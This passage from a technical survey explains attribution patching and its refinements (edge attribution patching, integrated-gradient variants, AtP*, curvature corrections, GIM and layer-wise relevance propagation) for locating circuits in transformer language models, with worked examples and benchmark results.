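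Patching one component at a time has the same limitation, since it also gives −3 for each. Nanda's example is a name mover head, which needs information about both which name the sentence repeats and where the names are. If a patch prompt changed both facts, restoring either one alone might do little. Nanda therefore recommends prompts that differ in a single feature. An experimenter who knows one of the interacting components can also patch it first and then run attribution patching on the altered model.

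Scores add up within a layer, so the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers overlap because an early head's gradient already includes its effect through later heads. The estimate can fail even for a single replacement, and Kramár and colleagues identified two ways it can give important components scores near zero.

### The same formula as gradient times input

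If the replacement activation is zero, the change in activation is $-a_{\text{orig}}$ and the score is $-a_{\text{orig}} \cdot \nabla f$. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to an internal activation instead of a token embedding. Nanda uses this version on attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient. It works on any text because it needs no patch prompt. But it also highlights heads that help the model predict that a name should come next. A well-chosen patch prompt would cancel the effect of these heads.

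When the replacement is nonzero, the matching formula is gradient times input with a baseline, $(x - x') \cdot g$, which dates from 2017. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls the two formulas "essentially identical". Researchers in input attribution wanted to know which words mattered to a prediction, while Nanda wanted a substitute for patching that took less compute and had not come across earlier work that used gradients to approximate patching.

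Patching provides a better baseline than zero vectors or padding because the model actually produces the replacement activation on a related prompt. However, the scores reflect only the difference between the two prompts. If the IOI prompts differ only in the second "John", every other token embedding is the same in both and scores exactly zero, including the first "Mary", which the model has to copy.

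### From components to edges

A component's score does not show which later components use its output. Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so one can draw the model as a graph with an edge from every component to every later one. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes $u$'s output only in the input to $v$, and all other components still receive the original. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The linear estimate for an edge is

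$$\hat{c}(u \to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{patch}} - z_u^{\text{orig}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)},$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$.

Edge scores can reveal effects that cancel in a component's total. Suppose $u$'s output changes by (1, 1), and only $v$ and $w$ take that output as input. If the gradient is (2, 0) at the input of $v$ and (0, −2) at the input of $w$, the edge scores are 2 and −2. The score for $u$ is 0, because the gradient at its output is the sum of those two gradients.

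Nanda described this formula and tried it on pairs of heads. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned it into a method for finding circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP), which keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the established automated method, ACDC. ACDC patches edges one at a time and deletes those that hardly affect the result, so the compute it needs grows with the number of edges.

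Syed and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks: IOI, ordering years, and completing Python documentation. They treated the circuits that researchers had already found by hand as correct, and measured how well each method separated the edges in those circuits from the rest. EAP did best on two tasks and on average. ACDC did best on the third when it used KL divergence, a measure of how far the whole next-token distribution moves. EAP cannot use this metric because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero.

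EAP's success is surprising, since it only estimates what ACDC measures, and not very accurately. On the documentation task, which uses a small model, EAP scores had an $R^2$ of only 0.27 with exact patching effects and tended to be about twice as large. But to select a circuit, a method only has to rank the right edges above the others. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits found by hand are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison. They got better results by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, and they recommend this sequence.

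Another limitation follows from the two-component example. EAP scores each edge as though every other edge were intact, but isolating a circuit removes thousands of edges at once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) makes this objection and proposes optimising all the edges together.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

EAP inherits the saturation problem of gradient times input, and Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients:

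$$\hat{c}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{patch}} - z_u^{\text{orig}}\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{e_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{m}(e_{\text{orig}} - e_{\text{patch}})}.$$

Here $e$ stands for the embeddings of a whole prompt. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is not zero on the blended inputs. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations inside the model generally do not, so the completeness guarantee of integrated gradients does not apply to the edge scores.

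Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by circuit faithfulness instead of overlap with known circuits. They ran GPT-2 small on the original prompts and replaced the value of every edge outside the circuit with its value on the patch prompts. They then rescaled the metric so that 1 is the full model's performance on the original prompts and 0 is its performance on the patch prompts. For comparison, they also built circuits from exact patching scores.

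| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | Circuits from exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off at about 0.6 with the logit difference | Quickly pass 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both eventually pass 0.8 | Better up to about 500 edges |
| Choosing a later year | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Naming a capital's country | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher | No clear advantage |
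| Subject-verb agreement | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoid this failure |
| Naming a category (diamonds are gems) | With KL divergence, EAP-IG reaches 1 at 2,000 edges and EAP about half that | Below EAP-IG with KL divergence |

EAP can fail, as it did on the agreement task. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received input only from the patch prompt. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, an edge that is necessary for the task.

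The improvement comes from getting a few important edges right, which has a large effect on the circuit because most edges hardly matter. EAP-IG's top 50 or so edges matched the top edges from exact patching better than EAP's did, and its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. Across all edges, however, its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking agreed less well with the exact ranking.

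This also explains how two circuits can share most of their components and still differ in faithfulness. EAP's circuits overlapped heavily with those found by hand, yet some did not work. Hanna and colleagues found similar mismatches when they ran the circuit for one task on another. The circuits for naming countries and naming categories had a node overlap of 0.58 (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit). The category circuit kept 0.61 of the performance on the country task, but the country circuit kept only 0.2 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that comes from pairs with very high or very low overlap, and moderate overlap predicted little about faithfulness. The comparison between EAP and ACDC therefore shows that EAP recovers much of what researchers found by hand, but it is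 weak evidence that EAP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Scoring learned features

Heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated behaviours, so a high score can be hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the same estimate to the features of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

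where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part that the features fail to reproduce. By the chain rule, the metric's gradient with respect to $f_i$ is $v_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. A feature's score is this number times the change in $f_i$, and the error's score is $\Delta\varepsilon \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$.

For example, suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the two feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the feature strengths change by 1 and 3 and the error changes by (0.1, 0), the scores are 2, −3 and 0.2. Their sum, −0.8, equals the dot product of the gradient with the whole activation change, (1.1, 3). Scoring the error term keeps the part of the effect that the features don't account for.

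Marks and colleagues found the plain estimate accurate for most features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, but too low in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged gradients over ten points, as in integrated gradients. Unlike EAP-IG, their method moves the internal activation itself in a straight line. With enough steps, it would give the exact effect of replacing that one activation, but it needs separate passes for each successive stage of the network. Hanna and colleagues report that it performs about as well as EAP-IG but runs more slowly. For an edge between two features, Marks and colleagues multiply the gradient of the metric with respect to the later feature by the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one.

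On subject-verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This comparison is biased towards features, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely reduced the circuits' maximum performance. Marks and colleagues left the first two layers out of the faithfulness test because components there tend to respond to particular words, which may not occur in new sentences. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later used feature circuits to test relevance patching.

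A second experiment tested whether the scores could help correct a model. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier was right about profession 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. Attribution using zero as the replacement value produced a circuit of 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and switched them off. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining on the same biased biographies then raised accuracy to 93.1%, level with a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers measured the effect of removing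 the features directly, so this result does not depend on the linear estimate being accurate.

### Keeping token positions apart

EAP usually sums an edge's scores over all token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two resulting errors. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and looks useless. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two positions, although its largest effect is greater. For IOI in GPT-2 small, summing absolute values to prevent cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

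PEAP scores each edge separately at each position. It also needs edges between positions, which run through attention. For each head, PEAP replaces one query, key or value vector, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. It therefore computes the softmax inside the head exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the model.

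Positions are easy to match when all prompts follow one template, but in ordinary text the same role can fall on different tokens. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the edge scores within each pair of spans and average over examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can design and apply the labels, and it did so better when they also gave it the tokens with high gradient-times-input scores.

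In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the year task. Some of this difference comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position must include each edge at every position. The language model's labels worked about as well as human ones. The method requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, which limits it to fairly uniform datasets.

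### Replacing weights instead of activations

A component can have a large patching effect because it passes on a signal that earlier components created. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, look for the place where training stored an ability. They take a base model and its instruction-tuned version, copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and run it on the same input. The metric $\mathcal{F}$ is the similarity between the residual stream at a chosen layer and a direction associated with following the instruction. Trying every neuron this way is as slow as activation patching, so they use the same first-order estimate with weights in place of activations:

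$$\mathrm{Attr}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{p \in c} \big(\theta_p^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_p^{\text{base}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{F}}{\partial \theta_p}\right].$$

The sum is over the weights $\theta_p$ that the patch would replace in component $c$. The gradient comes from the base model, and $G$ is the difference in $\mathcal{F}$ between the two models.

Sun and colleagues compared the estimate with exact weight patching on six instructions, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. The table shows the share of top components from exact patching that the estimate also ranked at the top, and the running times for neurons.

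| Model | Top 20 heads shared | Top 1,000 neurons shared | Exact method, all neurons | Estimate, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

These overlaps are far above chance, since each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sun and colleagues use the estimate to choose candidates and then test them with exact weight patching. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, a list of 1,000 candidates would miss about half of the exact method's top 1,000.

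## When the linear estimate is wrong, and how it is corrected

Attribution patching extrapolates from the slope of the output metric at the original prompt. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the activation's original and patched values. Most corrections aim to find important components that score near zero, because checking only the top-ranked components with exact patching misses them.

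### Saturated attention

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's attention score (the query-key product that goes into the softmax) is 6 higher than the second's. If the gap between the scores is $x$, the softmax gives the first token a weight of $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which here is $\sigma(6) \approx 0.998$. A patch that lowers the gap by 8, to −2, reduces the weight to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, a change of −0.88. But the slope at the original gap is $\sigma(6)(1 - \sigma(6)) \approx 0.0025$, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

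The estimate can also be too large. If the two scores start out equal, the slope is 0.25 and the same patch gets an estimate of −2, although the weight can fall by no more than 0.5.

AtP\*, the corrected method that Kramár and colleagues propose, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query, it combines the query from the patch prompt with the keys from the original prompt to get new attention weights. The score is then

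$$\hat{c}(q) = \sum_j \big(A_j^{\text{patch}} - A_j^{\text{orig}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_j}.$$

If the metric in the example rises by 5 per unit of attention to the first token and by 1 per unit to the second, the corrected score is −0.88 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 ≈ −3.5, while the plain gradient gives −0.08.

Keys take more work to correct than queries because every later position can attend to them. Recomputing the softmax separately for each of $T$ keys takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. But changing one key's score doesn't change the ratios between the weights on the other tokens, so a single number determines the whole new distribution. This reduces the number of operations to the order of $T^2$. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Values need no correction because the head's output is linear in them.

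Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. Plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low, often those whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these errors.

MLP neurons can saturate too, but scoring the neuron's value after the nonlinearity is enough to correct this. The exact effect of patching is the same before or after the nonlinearity, and the estimate no longer has to approximate the nonlinearity. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang (2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*) measured a median error of 35% for neurons before the nonlinearity and 4% after it.

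### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the component seem unimportant. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so patching gives a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01.

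GradDrop, the other part of AtP\*, interrupts the cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then averages the sizes of the resulting scores:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{c}_{\ell}(n)\big|\right],$$

where $\hat{c}_\ell(n)$ is the score of component $n$ with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The average is 1.08/9 = 0.12. It is a coincidence that this is so close to 0.10, but the component is no longer near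 the bottom of the ranking.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain attribution patching had most underestimated in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Such high ratios are expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underestimate, its indirect effects must have cancelled each other.

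### How well AtP\* works, and what it can still miss

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them with exact patches. Attribution patching needed fewer than the alternatives, which included patching components in random order, in random subsets and in fixed blocks. AtP\* improved on it. The methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages of ordinary text, so the results do not depend on carefully matched prompts.

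Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the need for GradDrop and its extra backward passes. For averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They compared rankings, so their experiments do not measure how close the scores are to the true effects.

No correction guarantees that the method has found every important component, but patching random subsets of components can put an upper bound on the effect of any component it missed. Each component's effect is estimated as the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't. If the averages are −1.2 and −1.0, the estimate is −0.2. A statistical test then checks whether the data rule out the possibility that any component outside the top 1,024 has an effect of at least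 some size $\theta$. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which they do.

In one published example, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as the sample grew. The test assumes that the effects of components are roughly additive. Under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the estimate for a component is off by its total interaction with all other components times the probability of including each component in a subset.

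### Normalisation and large activations

Attribution patching is much less accurate for the residual stream than for attention heads. Zhang and Wang report median errors of 45% for the residual stream and 4% for attention heads in Pythia-410M, and 42% and 5% in GPT-2 small. Replacing the residual stream at one position changes everything earlier layers have written there, so the linear estimate has to hold over a much larger change in activation.

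Normalisation adds to the problem, because the original and replacement vectors often have similar lengths but point in different directions. Suppose a normalisation divides the final residual stream by its length, and the metric is the first entry of the result. Replacing the original stream (1, 0) with (0, 1) lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0), because raising the first entry raises the length in the same proportion, and a small change to the second entry hardly affects the length. The linear estimate of the change is therefore 0 instead of −1.

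Holding the divisor fixed at 1 makes the gradient (1, 0). Its dot product with the change, (−1, 1), is −1, the correct value. The estimate is exact here only because the vectors before and after the change have the same length. Nanda recommends holding the divisor fixed for large components, and layer-wise relevance propagation also treats it as a constant. Kramár and colleagues expected this to help most on the residual stream but left measuring it to later work.

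The output of a whole MLP layer is also a large activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 46% for MLP layers and 5% for attention heads. They also estimated how quickly the metric's curvature changes along the path of a patch to each attention head in GPT-2 small. The typical value in the first layer was more than 30 times the value in the middle layers, which they link to the first layer's longer path to the output. Both results suggest that the linear estimate should be especially inaccurate for the first MLP layer, although neither measures this directly. Edge attribution patching's failure on subject-verb agreement fits this explanation, since the more accurate methods gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings into that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the early layers did not stand out in this way.

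### Self-repair inside attention

In the cases so far, exact patching gives the right answer and the gradient misses it, but both can fail when several positions carry the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

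The gradient is also zero. Let $a_j$ be the attention score at position $j$, $s_j$ its softmax weight, and $g_j = \partial F / \partial s_j$ the effect of that weight on the metric $F$. Then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

A term is small if position $k$ has little weight or contributes the same as position $j$. When all the heavily weighted positions contribute the same, every term is small. Queries and keys act only through the attention scores, so the components that supply queries and keys also look unimportant.

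Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on the thresholds they chose. In the cases they identified, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Self-repair also happens between components, as with the backup name movers in IOI. Rushing and Nanda report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, in several model families, later components partly compensate for the removal of a single head, by an amount that varies between prompts.

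An attribution method that agreed perfectly with single-component patching would therefore repeat its mistakes about redundant components. Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate what would happen if the interacting parts changed together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the attention scores and evens out the weights. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 in the example, the product $s_1 s_3$, which determines the gradient for the first position, rises from 0.0045 to 0.030.
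- It holds the divisor in each normalisation constant, so a component's score no longer includes the rescaling of everything else.
- It halves the gradient wherever two computed quantities are multiplied. If $X = 3$, $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$, then $QK = 180$. The gradient estimate of the effect of setting $X$ to zero counts the change through $Q$ and again through $K$, for a total of 360. Halving it gives 180.

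The halving is exact when both factors depend fully on the component, but it reduces the estimate too much for a head that affects only the queries. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that GIM assumes every patch changes all the interacting attention scores. If a patch changes only one score, the right quantity to estimate is that score's individual effect.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits of many sizes by how much of the full model's metric they retain. GIM averaged 2.13, EAP-IG 1.56 and plain edge attribution patching 0.93, and GIM beat EAP-IG in all 11 combinations of model and task. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the answer. GIM and EAP-IG were about level on the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the attribution scores and is based on how closely the circuit matches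 the full model. GIM's advantage may therefore come from separating helpful from harmful components.

The softmax change seems to contribute least to these gains. To measure each change's contribution, Edin and colleagues scored input tokens, removed the top ones and recorded how far the prediction fell. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed divisor and 0.09 without the halving. In one Qwen model, dropping the softmax change improved this score on most datasets. Self-repair is well documented, but correcting for it explains only a small part of GIM's success.

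GIM does poorly at matching single-component patching. Zhang and Wang found that for the five most important heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM had an error of 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang approach the problem more generally, starting from the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching. For a change $\delta$ in one activation $a$, the error is

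$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

The first term is the curvature of the metric along the patch, and $L_3$ bounds how fast that curvature changes. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the rest of the model. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting for only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

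Computing $H$ itself would be far too slow, but a Hessian-vector product gives $H\delta$ without it. One backward pass computes the gradient $g$, and a second differentiates the number $g \cdot \delta$ with respect to $a$. The corrected estimate adds half of $\delta^\top H \delta$ to the usual score. Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|},$$

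where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the uncorrected estimate. A value near 1 means that the missing term is as large as the estimate itself.

In the saturated softmax example, the second derivative at a gap of 6 is about −0.00245, so the second-order term is half of that times $8^2$, or −0.079. The reliability score is about 4, a clear sign that the linear estimate is unreliable. Adding the second-order term gives −0.10, still far from the true change of −0.88, because the curvature at the starting point doesn't account for how steep the function becomes further along. Dividing the patch into five steps, and recomputing the slope and curvature at each, gives −0.92. Using $K$ steps reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

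The table gives errors for the five heads with the largest patching effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The metric is the log-probability of the correct token. Integrated gradients here moves one head's activation at a time, in ten steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
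| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Integrating along a single head's path gives its exact patching effect if enough steps are used. If errors of 40% remain after ten steps, and are almost the same after five, curvature along the path is probably not their main cause.

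The correction can change which heads a circuit includes. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is part of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found. It ranks seventh by its true effect of 0.77, but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.17 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. On the year task, the share of the true top five heads that the method found rose from 70% to 83% with five steps.

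### Deciding what to correct

Zhang and Wang recommend a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix, which scores every component with attribution patching, flags those with a high $\tilde{R}$, and applies the curvature correction only to them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. In a sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. $\tilde{R}$ was much more accurate when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects, where dividing by a tiny estimate makes it unstable.

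However, calculating $\tilde{R}$ for every component already requires the Hessian-vector product for each, which also gives the one-step correction. Selecting which components to correct therefore saves work only if the correction is slower, such as the multi-step version.

The main argument for the correction is that it takes less compute than integrated gradients. When both used ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction did better on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten-step integration takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on tasks with models of this size.

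They attribute the speed to computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and taking each component's share of it. But those shares include interactions between components. In the earlier example, $F = a + b + 2ab$, attribution patching correctly gives −3 for replacing either activation alone. The shared product adds 1 to each score, making both −2. The scores then sum to −4, the true effect of replacing both, but each is wrong for a single patch. Avoiding this error requires a separate product for each component, but patching the component directly takes only one forward pass and is exact.

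*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, makes that comparison. One Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, though the team ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time. They also timed the methods on IOI for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. They report error as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

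| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the top-ranked neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| The same, with AtP\* choosing the neurons | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
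| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step method took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. The curvature correction is faster than integrating each head's path, but on this evidence, exact patching is a better way to check a few hundred components.

Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, relies on errors on one prompt tending to have the same sign. It patches 64 neurons drawn evenly from across the ranking, takes the median error of their scores, and adds it to the score of every unpatched neuron. It also patches another 192 neurons, those with the largest scores. On three tasks with Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time for exact patches alone. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so Guided-AP mainly improves the estimated sizes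 of the smaller ones. The sample has to be representative, since the error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the median from the top-ranked neurons instead.

A head's error can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of heads across 50 prompts, choosing the heads with the largest scores on each prompt. They used each measured head's average error to correct its average score on 100 new prompts, and left the other heads' scores unchanged. For factual questions, the correction reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%, although the patches covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured each head mainly on the prompts where its score was largest.

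## Dividing the output backward: layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers

Most corrections to attribution patching add computation, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the single backward pass and changes the derivatives used in it. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to find which pixels contributed to an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer to score attention heads, and later researchers worked out rules for each kind of transformer layer.

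### Relevance and the propagation coefficient

LRP treats the output metric as a quantity to divide. If the logit difference is 3.5, the inputs to the last layer receive shares of 3.5, called relevance. Each layer below then divides the relevance it receives among its own inputs, down to the token embeddings. If $R_i^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance of the $i$-th activation at layer $\ell$, conservation requires that

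$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell)}.$$

Completeness, the guarantee of integrated gradients, covers only the scores of the inputs. Conservation applies at every layer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write the relevance of an activation $a_i$ as

$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the propagation coefficient. If $\rho_i$ is the ordinary gradient, this is gradient times input. LRP calculates $\rho_i$ with the same chain rule but treats some part of a layer as a constant when it takes the derivative. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, a function called `detach` does this. A detached quantity keeps its value, so the model's output stays the same and only the backward pass changes.

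Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used this trick for attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues later proved that it reproduces the standard LRP rules for every transformer layer and extended it to AttnLRP. Compared with software that computes relevance explicitly at each layer, their version of AttnLRP ran almost twice as fast on BERT base and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2 1B.

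A theorem of Euler's shows where ordinary gradients break conservation. If multiplying all inputs of a function $f$ by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$, then

$$\sum_i a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = k f.$$

Gradient times input therefore conserves relevance only when $k = 1$. A linear layer without biases has $k = 1$, normalisation has $k = 0$, and a product of two activations has $k = 2$. The LRP rules for normalisation and products change the derivative so that the scores add up to the output again.

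### Linear layers

The zero rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the neuron's value is 1, and a relevance of 1 arrives from above. The inputs receive 3 and −2. This is the same as gradient times input, so linear layers need no change to the backward pass.

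The individual shares are larger than the total because the contributions partly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the neuron's value is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would be split into shares of 30 and −29. The epsilon rule limits the size of the shares by adding a small number $\varepsilon$, with the sign of the neuron's value, to the denominator. In the first example, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gives shares of 2.4 and −1.6. They sum to 0.8, and the rule discards the remaining 0.2.

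The gamma rule reduces noise by giving more weight to positive contributions. When no input is negative, it replaces each $w_{ij}$ in the zero rule with $w_{ij} + \gamma \max(0, w_{ij})$. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions of 3 and −2 count as 6 and −2, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. These still sum to 1, but they no longer show the effect of removing an input. Removing the second input would raise the neuron's value by 2, not by 0.5.

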